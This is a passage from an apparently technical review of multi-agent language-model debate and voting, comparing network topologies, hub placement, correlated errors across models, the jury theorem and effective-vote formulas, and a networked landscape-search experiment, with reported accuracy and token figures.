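Some of this variation may come from other parts of the debate procedure. Motger and colleagues estimate that any debate setup involves about a dozen interacting design choices, and they warn that comparisons between studies are unreliable when researchers don't report them. Still, the direct comparisons agree fairly well. Removing most of the links raises average accuracy by up to about one point or lowers it by up to about two, and often reduces token use by 40 percent or more.

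### Do designed networks beat random ones?

The choice of links may matter even if their number hardly does. Several recent methods give each agent two peers per round, as in a ring, but try to pick useful ones. The natural baseline is a random network with the same number of links, since it takes about as much compute and needs no design.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, made this comparison with eight copies of one model. The debates ran for 14 rounds, and each agent read two peers in every round after the first. The rules differed in how they chose those peers:

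- In the ring, each agent kept the same two neighbours throughout.
- In the small-world version, each agent kept one neighbour and drew the other at random each round.
- Under random routing, each agent drew two different peers afresh each round.
- Under guided routing, a controller switched between these three patterns depending on how much the agents disagreed and how often they changed their answers.
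- A learned method used practice questions to estimate which links were worth keeping.

With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy over five tests was 76.3 percent for the ring, 77.1 for small-world links, 76.9 for random routing, 76.5 for guided routing and 76.3 for the learned method. Each used about 57,000 tokens per question. Judging by the percentages, each test had roughly 50 questions, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Learning which agents to connect may also help little when all eight are identical copies, since none is consistently better than another.

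The ring and random routing nearly tied, even though they isolate agents to very different degrees over a whole debate. Both have the same density in any one round, but in a ring of eight, an agent never directly reads five of the others. Under random routing, the chance that an agent never draws a particular peer in 13 exchanges is (5/7)¹³, or about 1 percent, so almost every agent eventually reads all the others. If transient diversity helped because isolation protected good minority answers, the ring should have done better than random routing, but it did not.

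Shortening the debate made a much larger difference to token use. When Wang and colleagues stopped random routing after round 3, GPT-4o-mini scored 77.3 percent with 12,400 tokens per question, 78 percent fewer than in the full 14 rounds. Longer debates therefore did not improve these agents' answers. Wang and colleagues did not report results for a complete network or a vote on the first answers, so their experiment compares sparse designs only with each other.

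Feng and colleagues did find an advantage for designed links. Their method, PEAR, asks each agent to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. In every round, a program considers many possible networks in which each agent hears from two others, and gives each network a score:

*S* = 0.4*T* − 0.7*I* − 0.7*L*.

Here *T* is the share of links that run from a confident agent to an unsure one with a different answer. *I* measures how much influence the senders already have, based on how often others have accepted their criticisms. *L* is a penalty for senders with a confidence of 1 or 2. All three lie between 0 and 1, and the program is more likely to choose a network with a high score.

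In the egg problem, suppose two agents are sure of 18 and three are unsure but lean towards 26. PEAR will tend to send the confident agents' criticisms to the unsure ones. If the confident agents had settled on 26 instead, PEAR would spread that wrong answer just as efficiently. The method therefore depends on confidence being a sign of correctness, and the influence penalty limits the damage when it isn't.

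PEAR averaged 74.8 percent accuracy, 5.7 points more than random routing, using a similar number of tokens. About 68 percent of its links joined agents with different answers, compared with 50 percent under random routing. Its agents also corrected slightly more of their wrong answers and abandoned slightly fewer of their right ones.

PEAR's advantage looks smaller when more questions are used. Feng and colleagues reran two open models on all the questions in two tests, one with 817 and the other with 500. PEAR's average lead over the best fixed network in those four comparisons was 2.0 points, down from 3.5 on the smaller samples. With one model, Qwen2.5-14B, the ring beat the complete network by 41.0 to 38.5 percent on 200 mathematics questions but lost by 34.4 to 42.0 percent on all 500, so a few hundred questions are weak evidence of which network is better. The full runs did not include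 random links. The paper's significance tests also use different scores from its table of full results, for example 48.6 instead of 44.2 percent for PEAR with the same model on the same 500 questions, so it is hard to know how much weight to give those tests.

Gou and Liu's method, DySCo, scores links between agents by the sender's past reliability and confidence, whether the two agents disagree, how relevant the sender's role is to the task, and the resources the message would use. Its accuracy averaged 82.7 percent, against 78.9 for random links and 80.8 for the complete network, and it used less than a third of the complete network's tokens. But DySCo also weights the final vote by trust and can use a separate program or model to check the agents' reasoning. Choosing links by past reliability alone gave 80.2 percent, slightly below the complete network. Better choice of peers may therefore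 explain only part of DySCo's gain.

The table collects the average accuracies, in percent. Only the figures within a row are comparable, because the models and questions differ between rows.

| Source | Complete | Ring or cycle | Random sparse links | Links chosen from agents' answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | 65.6 | 66.5 | – | – |
| Regan and colleagues | 67.7 | – | 68.2 | – |
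| Gou and Liu | 80.8 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 82.7 |
| Feng and colleagues | 69.0 | 67.9 | 69.0 | 74.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | – | 76.3 | 76.9 | 76.5 |

These results may conflict less than they seem to. The guided routing that Wang and colleagues tested changes the overall pattern of links but ignores which agent holds which answer, whereas PEAR and DySCo decide which agent should hear from which. Plausibly, the overall pattern hardly matters but sending a message to the right agent does. However, the developers of PEAR and DySCo ran the tests that favour them, and none of these studies compares either method with random routing that stops after round 3.

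### Newer models

Much of the evidence for sparse debate comes from GPT-3.5, which made many mistakes that its peers could correct. Wang and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with three newer OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither the ring nor guided routing clearly outperformed random routing in any of the twelve pairings of model and test, including those with GPT-4o-mini. Averaged over three tests, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 78.9 percent in the ring and 79.3 percent with random routing. When the random debates stopped after round 3, it scored 82.0 percent with less than a quarter of the tokens. But stopping early lowered GPT-4.1's score on grade-school problems from 96.0 to 91.3 percent.

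The two small commercial models that Feng and colleagues tested did somewhat better with more links. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano averaged 72.3 percent in the complete network and 69.9 percent in the ring, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 72.5 and 69.5 percent. With random sparse links, both models scored within about a point of their complete-network averages. PEAR scored 78 percent with each model.

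None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026, and all of them gave the agents little room to reason. Feng and colleagues limited each response to 512 tokens. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.6 Luna used about 420 tokens per call, including the question and the two answers it read. A model that reasons at length before answering will probably make fewer mistakes for other agents to correct, so the network's effect may be even smaller. The effect could also be larger on problems hard enough to make such models disagree.

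All of these tasks also have fixed evidence, so none of them could reproduce Zollman's trap. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) instead tests language models on the landscape search that Mason and Watts gave to people, where each guess determines what an agent learns.

### Who should sit at the centre?

In a network with hubs, a few agents reach many others, so the quality of those agents can matter far more than the number of links. A ring has no such agents because every position is alike.

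Regan and colleagues tested this in 25-agent scale-free networks, in which most agents have few links and a few have many. They told the two best-connected agents, the hubs, to defend a given answer throughout the debate, and left those two out of the final vote. The group scored 64.8 percent when the hubs were ordinary agents, 88.1 percent when they defended the right answer, and 43.8 percent when they defended a wrong one. Giving the same instructions to two agents at the edge of the network changed the score by less than a percentage point.

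Both hub results are extreme cases, because real agents don't know the answer in advance and don't stay wrong on every question. The figures imply that stubborn hubs improve the group if they are right more than 47 percent of the time. This calculation overstates the gain from hubs that run the same model as the other agents, because they will tend to be wrong on the questions the others get wrong, where the group most needs help.

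A more realistic design puts a stronger model at the centre. Li and colleagues connected one GPT-3.5 agent and five Mistral 7B agents in a star, where every other agent is linked only to the central one. On the harmlessness task, the group scored 67.0 percent with GPT-3.5 at the centre and 65.8 percent with it at the edge. GPT-3.5's answer reached every other agent in one round from the centre, but from the edge it had to pass through a weaker agent first, and some information was lost. The gain is small, and GPT-3.5 alone had scored about 66 percent on the same task, so using only the stronger model would have worked nearly as well and cost much less.

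A hub brings no clear benefit when there is no stronger model to fill it. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, where all five agents ran the same model, the star had the lowest average accuracy of any network, at 67.4 percent. On some tests its accuracy peaked in the second round and then fell, which they attribute to hubs spreading their own mistakes. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) examines how injected bias spreads in a star and four other five-agent networks. One designated agent makes the final decision in the star, chain and cycle, while agents in the denser networks vote, so any difference in robustness could come from the decision rule as well as the links.

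Hubs may be more useful when the evidence is scattered. Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025), in *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, ran networks of 100 small language models for ten rounds. Each agent had its own document. 35 percent of the documents were correct, and the rest were incorrect, incomplete or empty. More agents ended with the right answer when the correct documents went to the most influential agents. Giving them to agents with little influence made hardly any difference. More agents also reached the right answer when the best-connected positions went to a model with 8 billion parameters rather than one with 3 billion.

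Jain and colleagues also found that networks with strong hubs spread correct information better than networks with random links, the opposite of what Regan and colleagues found. The results may differ because the evidence was distributed differently. In Regan and colleagues' debates, every agent had the whole question, so a hub could pass on only its own opinion. In Jain and colleagues' networks, a hub could pass a fact from an agent that had the right document to dozens that did not. Jain and colleagues did not vary density on its own, so their results don't show how many links a group needs when only some agents have the evidence.

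The content of the messages also mattered. On questions about novels, an average of 54 percent of agents ended up with the right answer when they shared only their answers, compared with 70 percent when each message could contain up to 100 tokens. The standard deviation between runs fell from 42 to 5 percentage points. The large spread with bare answers suggests that those groups tended to end up either mostly right or mostly wrong.

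Hubs also make the outcome less predictable. When Jain and colleagues handed out the documents at random, final accuracy varied more in networks with strong hubs than in chains or trees. A designer who knows which agents have good evidence can use a hub to spread it, but without that knowledge, a hub is riskier than a ring or random links.

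## How well do separate answers combine when the models never communicate?

Voting without communication usually does at least as well as debate among copies of a small model, and it uses much less computation. Without communication, members can't talk each other out of right answers or correct wrong ones. Their disagreement lasts until the vote and affects only the count. The benefit of voting depends mainly on how often the members make the same mistakes.

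### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic result in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and they err independently. The majority is then right more often than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. For five voters who are each right with probability 0.6, the chance that at least three are right is

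10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68.

If 25 independent voters are each right with probability 0.6, their majority is right 85 percent of the time. But if each is right with probability 0.4, a majority of five is right only 32 percent of the time and a majority of 25 only 15 percent. Voting strengthens whichever answer the models already lean towards, whether or not it is right.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the vote also depends on whether the wrong answers match. Suppose five runs are each right with probability 0.4 on the egg problem. If every mistaken run leaves out the muffins and answers 26, the vote is right 32 percent of the time. If every mistaken run gives a different number, two right answers are enough to win, and the vote is right at least 66 percent of the time. This helps explain why self-consistency works well on arithmetic, where there are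 many ways to go wrong.

Combining answers protects less against mistakes on multiple-choice questions, because one tempting option can attract most of the wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

### The effective number of votes

Statisticians have a simple measure of how much shared error costs a group. Suppose each of *n* votes has the same variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation *r*. The average of the votes then has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, while the average of *m* independent votes has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

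*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten models with *r* = 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent votes. Adding more models barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

The formula describes the spread of an average, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) works that out for three voters whose chance of being right varies from question to question. If each is right with overall probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

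*p*(*p* + *r*(1 − *p*))(3 − 2*p* − *r*(1 − 2*p*)) / (1 + *r*).

With *p* = 0.6, the majority of three voters is right 64.8 percent of the time when their errors are independent, 60.8 percent when *r* is 0.5, and 60 percent when all three are always right or wrong together. A correlation of 0.5 therefore removes more than four-fifths of the gain from voting. The paper applies this to trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. The majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with the 64.9 percent expected if the errors had been independent.

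### How correlated are the errors of different models?

Trading calls are an extreme case, but researchers have found substantial correlations in many other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

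Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. Better models therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes coincide.

Even models that had nothing in common would agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing predicts, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the figures, since good models would agree on an answer that the test marks as wrong. But shared wrong answers make a vote less accurate, whatever causes them.

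Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation *r*. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. The first five provide 1.96 of these, so the last four add only 0.22. On two similar datasets, the nine were worth 2.35 and 2.48 votes. The corresponding figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8.

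All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. "Right" here means matching the most common label among 100 people, and many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so the shared errors may come from reading a sentence the same way rather than from reasoning badly. Even so, agreement is much weaker evidence than the jury theorem implies.

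Pairwise correlations can also underestimate how often every model fails on the same question. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail on 2.1 percent. Voting cannot solve those 17 problems, because no model proposed the right answer.

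### Why repeated samples make the same mistakes

Samples from one model vary a lot in their wording and are independent draws on any one question, but they still tend to be wrong on the same questions, because the chance of a right answer varies so much from question to question. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time overall. On 60 of 100 questions with two possible answers, each run is right with probability 0.9, and on the other 40 with probability 0.15. A majority vote of five runs is right on 99 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second, or 60.5 percent overall. This is half a point better than a single run, compared with the gain of eight points that the jury theorem gives if every question has a 60 percent chance of a right answer.

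Voting removes random variation between runs but not the model's tendency to get particular questions right or wrong. In this example, *r* is the variance across questions in the model's chance of being right, divided by 0.6 × 0.4, which gives about 0.56. It would be 1 if the model were always right on some questions and always wrong on the rest, even if every run phrased its reasoning differently.

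Chen found a correlation of 0.80 among repeated samples from one model and 0.42 among different models of similar accuracy. At those correlations, ten samples from the single model would be worth 1.2 independent votes, and ten different models would be worth 2.1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation* (2026) recounts a similar finding by psychologists that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps, but less than averaging estimates from different people.

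Raising the temperature or rewording the prompt may not make a model's answers much more varied. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which neither change stopped one model from writing similar programs. In its original tests, self-consistency nonetheless raised PaLM-540B's score by about 18 points. Gains that large require a model that often gets a question wrong by chance, on a task where its wrong answers differ from one another.

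### Does talking add anything to voting?

Debate would improve on voting if reading each other's answers moved the agents towards the truth on average. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that ordinary debate doesn't do this. In their model, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer, much as Zollman's 2010 agents started with imaginary successes and failures. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one has a belief of 3/5, or 0.6, in the right answer. Each round then has two steps:

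1. Each agent draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, the many-answer version of the beta distribution, and samples an answer from them. Overall, it gives the right answer with a probability equal to its belief.
2. Each agent reads its own and its neighbours' answers and adds 1 to an answer's count each time that answer appears.

Suppose five identical agents start with counts of 3 and 2 and all read one another. On average, three of the five answers are right, which takes the counts to 6 and 4 and leaves the belief at 0.6. Four right answers would raise it to 0.7, and two would lower it to 0.5. Averaged over all possible outcomes, these changes cancel exactly. The belief is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value.

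The result assumes that agents don't work through the question again and that they count answers while ignoring the reasons for them, so a right answer influences them no more than a wrong one. It also assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, which holds for identical agents in a complete network. Choi and colleagues prove a related result for agents with different beliefs, in which a measure of the whole group's belief stays constant.

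Zollman's scientists avoid this problem because they get data by testing the treatment, and those data favour the truth on average. The debating agents in this model receive only samples of what the group already believed.

The final vote can become less accurate even when belief stays constant. Before the debate in the example, the five agents err independently, and the majority is right 68 percent of the time. After one round, their errors are correlated because they have all read the same five answers. If they answer again and vote, the majority is right about 67 percent of the time, although each agent is still right 60 percent of the time. In a ring, the agents share fewer sources, so the loss after one round is smaller, and with no links there is no loss. Under these assumptions, sparse communication can at best reduce the loss.

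### The experiments behind the argument

Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate in groups of five on seven tests, using two small open models. In the centralised version, one agent combined the responses each round. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
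| Complete network, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Complete network, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse network, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Sparse network, 5 rounds | 71.6 | 67.5 |
| Centralised, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Voting beat debate with both models, and it used five responses per question, compared with 15 for two rounds of debate, counting the first answers. But much of the gap for Qwen comes from a single arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99 percent and two-round debate 76. Without that test, Qwen averages 73.2 percent with voting and 73.4 percent with debate. Llama still does better with voting, by 69.7 to 67.2 percent.

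On the arithmetic test, Qwen's debate also scored below the average single agent, which was right 81 percent of the time. This suggests that reading other responses made the agents less accurate, which the neutral model doesn't predict. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, debate in the complete network came close to neutral, scoring within a point of the vote on both tests the researchers tried. The other forms of debate did worse on one of them, a set of grade-school word problems. The vote scored 94.3 percent there, while centralised debate reached at most 83.3, and sparse debate scored 84.3 after two rounds before recovering to 93.7 after three.

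To see what debate could achieve with a bias towards the truth, Choi and colleagues kept an agent's answer unchanged once it was right. Qwen's average rose to about 83 percent, but this method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answer. A practical substitute, in which agents sometimes adopted the previous round's majority answer, reached 76.3 percent. This was better than ordinary debate but slightly worse than voting without debate.

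### Ways to break the stalemate

Later papers mostly accept the mathematics but dispute the assumptions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, a 2026 paper on when voting is enough, compares Choi and colleagues' theory with an earlier one by Hu and colleagues. In Hu and colleagues' theory, interaction can amplify a correct answer that some agent already holds, and under extra conditions the debate beats the initial vote.

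Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, keep the counting model but give confident answers more weight. Suppose right answers carry 1.5 times the weight of wrong ones. If an agent starts with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, a round with three right answers out of five raises them to 7.5 and 4, and its belief in the right answer rises from 0.6 to 0.65. This works only if agents are more confident when they are right, so the researchers train them to report their confidence accurately and to use what others report. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) moves beliefs towards the truth in a different way, by training each agent to criticise what it has read before it updates its belief.

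Zhu and colleagues also start the debate from more varied answers, by sampling more responses than they need and keeping a set with as many different answers as possible. Their proof that this helps assumes that more distinct answers never lower the chance of success, which is not always true. If ten runs give 18 seven times and 26, 14 and 13 once each, starting the debate with one of each discards the information that 18 was the most common answer. Still, the two methods together beat both voting and ordinary debate on six tests.

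Some models may need no special training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, found that the small model Qwen2.5-3B behaved as the neutral theory predicts, while the newer Qwen3-4B kept improving on the initial vote. They split the net gain from debate into three parts:

gain = right minority answers recovered + new right answers − right majority answers lost.

Suppose the initial vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, a minority has the right answer on another 20, and nobody has it on the last 10. If debate recovers 30 percent of the minority answers, it gains 6 questions. If it also finds the right answer to one of the last 10 but spoils 5 percent of the majority's right answers, the net gain is 6 + 1 − 3.5 = 3.5 questions. If it spoiled 10 percent, the net gain would be zero. When Hao and colleagues compared GPT-4o debates with letting the agents reconsider alone,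 the gains and losses cancelled exactly.

### Comparisons at equal cost

A fair comparison between voting and debate gives both the same number of responses. Zhao and colleagues compared a vote of 20 samples from Qwen3-4B with debates of four agents over five rounds, taking the debate's answer from the third round. Across eight tests, debate averaged 74.8 percent and the vote 71.6. Most of this lead comes from one test of 60 questions, listed only as "Moral", where debate scored 50 percent and the vote 30. Over the other seven tests, debate's average lead is 0.8 points. Debate also uses more compute for the same number of responses, because debating agents read long prompts.

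Correlation between samples makes it easier for debate to beat voting in such comparisons at large budgets, because extra samples add little to the vote. With *r* = 0.8, five samples are equivalent to 1.19 independent votes and 20 samples to 1.23. At that point, almost any other use of the extra computation has a chance of doing better, such as letting each agent check its own work.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compares debate with isolated revision in groups of ten copies of a small model. Each agent answered and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it read the other nine agents' answers and shortened versions of their reasoning. In the isolated condition, it saw only its own previous answer. In a control condition, it was shown reasoning about unrelated problems. All three conditions had the same number of revisions and ended with a vote, but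 they differed in what the agents read. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkward numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult exam questions.

| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Isolated revision | Tokens used by debate, relative to isolated revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 3.4 times |
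| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 3.3 times |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 2.2 times |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 2.8 times |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 2.7 times |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 2.2 times |

Isolated revision beat debate in all six cases, though Llama's differences could be due to chance. Qwen did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading its peers' answers. The first row uses about a thousand questions, and the others use 100 each.

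The most dramatic result, for Ministral on GSM-Hard, deserves the least weight. Responses there were limited to 350 tokens, and Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of Ministral's apparent decline under debate to responses that reached the limit before giving a usable answer. The agents also saw at most 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, which makes mistakes harder to spot than in the full-text debates of Du and colleagues.

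Groups were also more likely to include a right answer when the agents worked alone. On GSM-Hard, at least one of the ten Qwen agents had the right answer on 39.7 percent of problems at the start. After two revisions, this rose to 70.3 percent when agents worked alone and 64.5 percent when they debated. With Ministral, it rose from 57 to 67 percent alone but fell to 53 percent in debate. Agents can evidently find new answers by trying again on their own, and debate removes some of the variety.

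Bertalanič and Fortuna had Qwen agents read two, four or nine peers, and debate never beat isolated revision at any of these settings. On GSM-Hard, agents gave the previous round's most common answer 69 percent of the time when they read two peers and 73 percent when they read nine. These figures overstate conformity, because some agents would have given that answer anyway, but the figures barely depend on the number of peers read.

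### When does a different model help?

Mixing models should reduce shared errors, but an unweighted vote also gives weaker models the power to overrule a stronger one. Suppose one model is right with probability 0.9 and two others with probability 0.6, all independently. The majority is right if the strong model and at least one other are right, or if the two weaker ones are right without it:

0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² ≈ 0.79.

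Adding the two weaker models lowers accuracy by 11 points, even though their errors are completely independent. In general, if the strong model is right with probability *p* and each of the others with probability *q*, the vote beats the strong model alone only when

*p*/(1 − *p*) < (*q*/(1 − *q*))².

A model that is right 90 percent of the time has odds of 9 to 1. For a three-model majority vote to beat that model alone when errors are independent, its two partners need odds better than 3 to 1, or an accuracy above 75 percent. When errors are correlated, the partners usually have to be even more accurate.

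Chen tested all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, a group's vote was ten points less accurate than its best member on hard exam questions and two points less accurate on easier ones. But among models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples of the best one by 2.7 points on average, and they stayed ahead in all 60 ways of splitting the samples. On competition mathematics, where the models' errors were more correlated, the lead shrank to 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

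Other large panels also score lower than their best member. Fifteen models voting on Colombian law scored 84.3 percent, while the best of them scored 90.5 percent alone. Kohli's nine models scored 77.7 percent on one dataset, where the best single model scored 84.2 percent. Kohli also tested two established remedies, one of which weights votes by accuracy, and found that they closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would achieve. A designer who knows which model is best may get better results by using it alone.

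Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from the probability that two models are both wrong. If their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, it is

*e*₁*e*₂ + *r*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

If two models each err 20 percent of the time, lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate at which both err from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Cutting both error rates to 15 percent while leaving *r* at 0.36 would reduce it more, to 6.8 percent. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from the internal activity of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered *r* from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second type of classifier, that rate rose slightly,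 from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

Selecting for diversity more directly gives small, consistent gains. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared especially diverse ensembles with others of similar ability on ten benchmarks. The diverse ones gave fewer wrong answers on all ten and more right answers on nine, by between 0.1 and 2.6 per 100 questions. On the tenth, a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 1.2 fewer right answers and 4.3 fewer wrong ones, and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. That is an improvement where a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

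### What a mixed group could gain by talking

A mixed group often contains a right answer that the vote misses. On Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of questions, 14 points above the vote. But this overstates what the models know, since 15 models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7 percent of the time. Chen found the same problem with graduate-level science questions. Every model failed on 10 of 79 questions when there were no options to choose from, but no question stumped them all in multiple-choice form. A model that guessed correctly has no good argument for its answer, so discussion can't help the group much in those cases.

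When a member has solved the problem, its reasoning might persuade the others. Wu, Li and Li (2025) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* with logic puzzles in which each character always lies, always tells the truth, or may do either. Teams, usually of three agents, discussed one character at a time and revised their answers after each discussion. On puzzles with four characters, the teams' vote was correct on 17 percent of them before the debate and 69 percent after it. On puzzles with eight, it rose from 3 to 36 percent.

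Before the debate, the average agent alone solved 35 percent of the four-character puzzles, twice as many as the vote. This can happen when weak agents outvote a strong one, and it leaves more room than usual for a debate to improve on the vote. But the agents also worked through each puzzle again, character by character, so comparing results before and after the debate doesn't show how much they gained from each other's arguments. Bertalanič and Fortuna's isolated agents also improved greatly just by revising their answers.

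Wu and colleagues found that teams of strong models did best at every level of difficulty, and that diversity added modest gains when a team included strong models. When all the agents were weak, changing the order or length of the debate made almost no difference. After adjusting for the agents' initial accuracy and the puzzle's size, they also found that final accuracy was somewhat higher on puzzles where the agents began without a clear majority. This is consistent with early disagreement being useful, but the teams were not randomly assigned to disagree.

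Weaker members of a mixed team may still fail to recognise a good argument. When they started in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34 percent of the time and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as little as 3.6 percent. A strong model can supply the right answer, but the vote improves only if enough of the others can tell that it is right.

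## Does connectivity matter when language models search for new solutions?

In the most direct test so far, shorter paths between agents raised their average score by about two points out of 100 but had no detectable effect on their final performance. This is a weak result, even though the original argument should apply best to search tasks, where agents' choices determine what they learn.

### Sixteen agents on a hidden landscape

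In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng gave language models the search game that Mason and Watts had given to people. Sixteen agents, all running OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, searched a grid of 101 by 101 cells. Each cell had a hidden score between 0 and 100, and only one peak reached 100. In each of 15 rounds, every agent picked a cell and learned its score. The agent's next prompt listed all its earlier picks and scores and those of its three neighbours. The agents had to maximise the sum of their scores, so each round spent exploring poor cells reduced the total they could reach.

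The researchers built 60 landscapes, 20 at each of three levels of difficulty. The easiest had one main peak. The hardest also had eight lower peaks, 70 to 85 points high, where a group could get stuck. Only about 5 percent of the cells in the hardest landscapes scored 80 or more. The agents played every landscape on all eight of the networks that Mason and Watts used. Each network joins the 16 agents with 24 links, so the density is always 1/5, but the average path length ranges from 2.20 to 3.87 steps.

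The researchers gave some groups one extra sentence in the first round, telling each agent to choose its first cell at random. For comparison, they also ran two kinds of Bayesian agent, programs that fit a smooth surface to all the scores they can see, then pick a cell using a rule that weighs its expected score against the uncertainty about it. In the table, ranges for the share of games cover the three levels of difficulty. The figures for people come from the original experiment, which used different landscapes, so the size of their slope can't be compared with the others.

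| Agents | Change in average score per extra step of path length | Games in which the group found a score of 99 or more | Picks within 3 cells of a neighbour's last pick | Average distance between agents in round 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model, default | −0.41 | 25–54% | 77% | 2–3 cells |
| Language model, random start | −1.37 | 62–76% | 86% | 2–3 cells |
| Bayesian agents | −0.99 and −1.26 | 91–99% | 74–75% | 2–3 cells |
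| People | −4.65 | – | 54% | 10 cells |

With random starts, groups in shorter-path networks earned significantly more points (p = 0.003). Going from the shortest to the longest average path lowered their earnings by about 1.37 × 1.67 = 2.3 points. The default agents' slope was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.62), but its margin of error also includes −1.37, the slope with random starts. The experiment therefore doesn't firmly establish that the network matters more after random starts.

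The average covers all 15 rounds, so it is higher for agents that find good cells early. In the last round alone, path length had no significant effect on any of the simulated agents. With shorter paths, agents reached good cells sooner, but apparently not better ones. Slower networks didn't gain an advantage on harder landscapes either, although Lazer and Friedman's simulations had predicted that they would. Such an advantage could have appeared, because even the groups with random starts missed the top of the highest peak in 24 to 38 percent of games.

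### Why the network made so little difference

The default agents had almost no diversity for a network to preserve. Of their 7,680 first picks, 7,677 were the exact centre of the grid, so 16 agents usually learned only one score between them in the first round instead of 16. On the hardest landscapes, a single random pick has a 5 percent chance of scoring 80 or more, while 16 random picks have about a 56 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of including at least one such score.

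The sentence asking for random starts raised the average score by 9.44 points, more than three times the whole effect of path length. It also raised the last round's score by 6.53 points. A network can slow the loss of differences between agents but can't create them. Hao and colleagues' copies of GPT-4o also agreed on most of their first answers, but here the initial agreement was nearly total. A designer who wants a group of identical agents to search widely should probably spread out their starting points before adjusting their links.

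Even after random starts, the average distance between agents soon fell from more than 40 cells to two or three. In the slowest network, a good discovery takes about four rounds to reach the average agent if every agent along the way copies it immediately. Agents that copy this readily can therefore all gather in one place well before round 15. People copied less and ended the game further apart, which gave their networks more time to affect the search.

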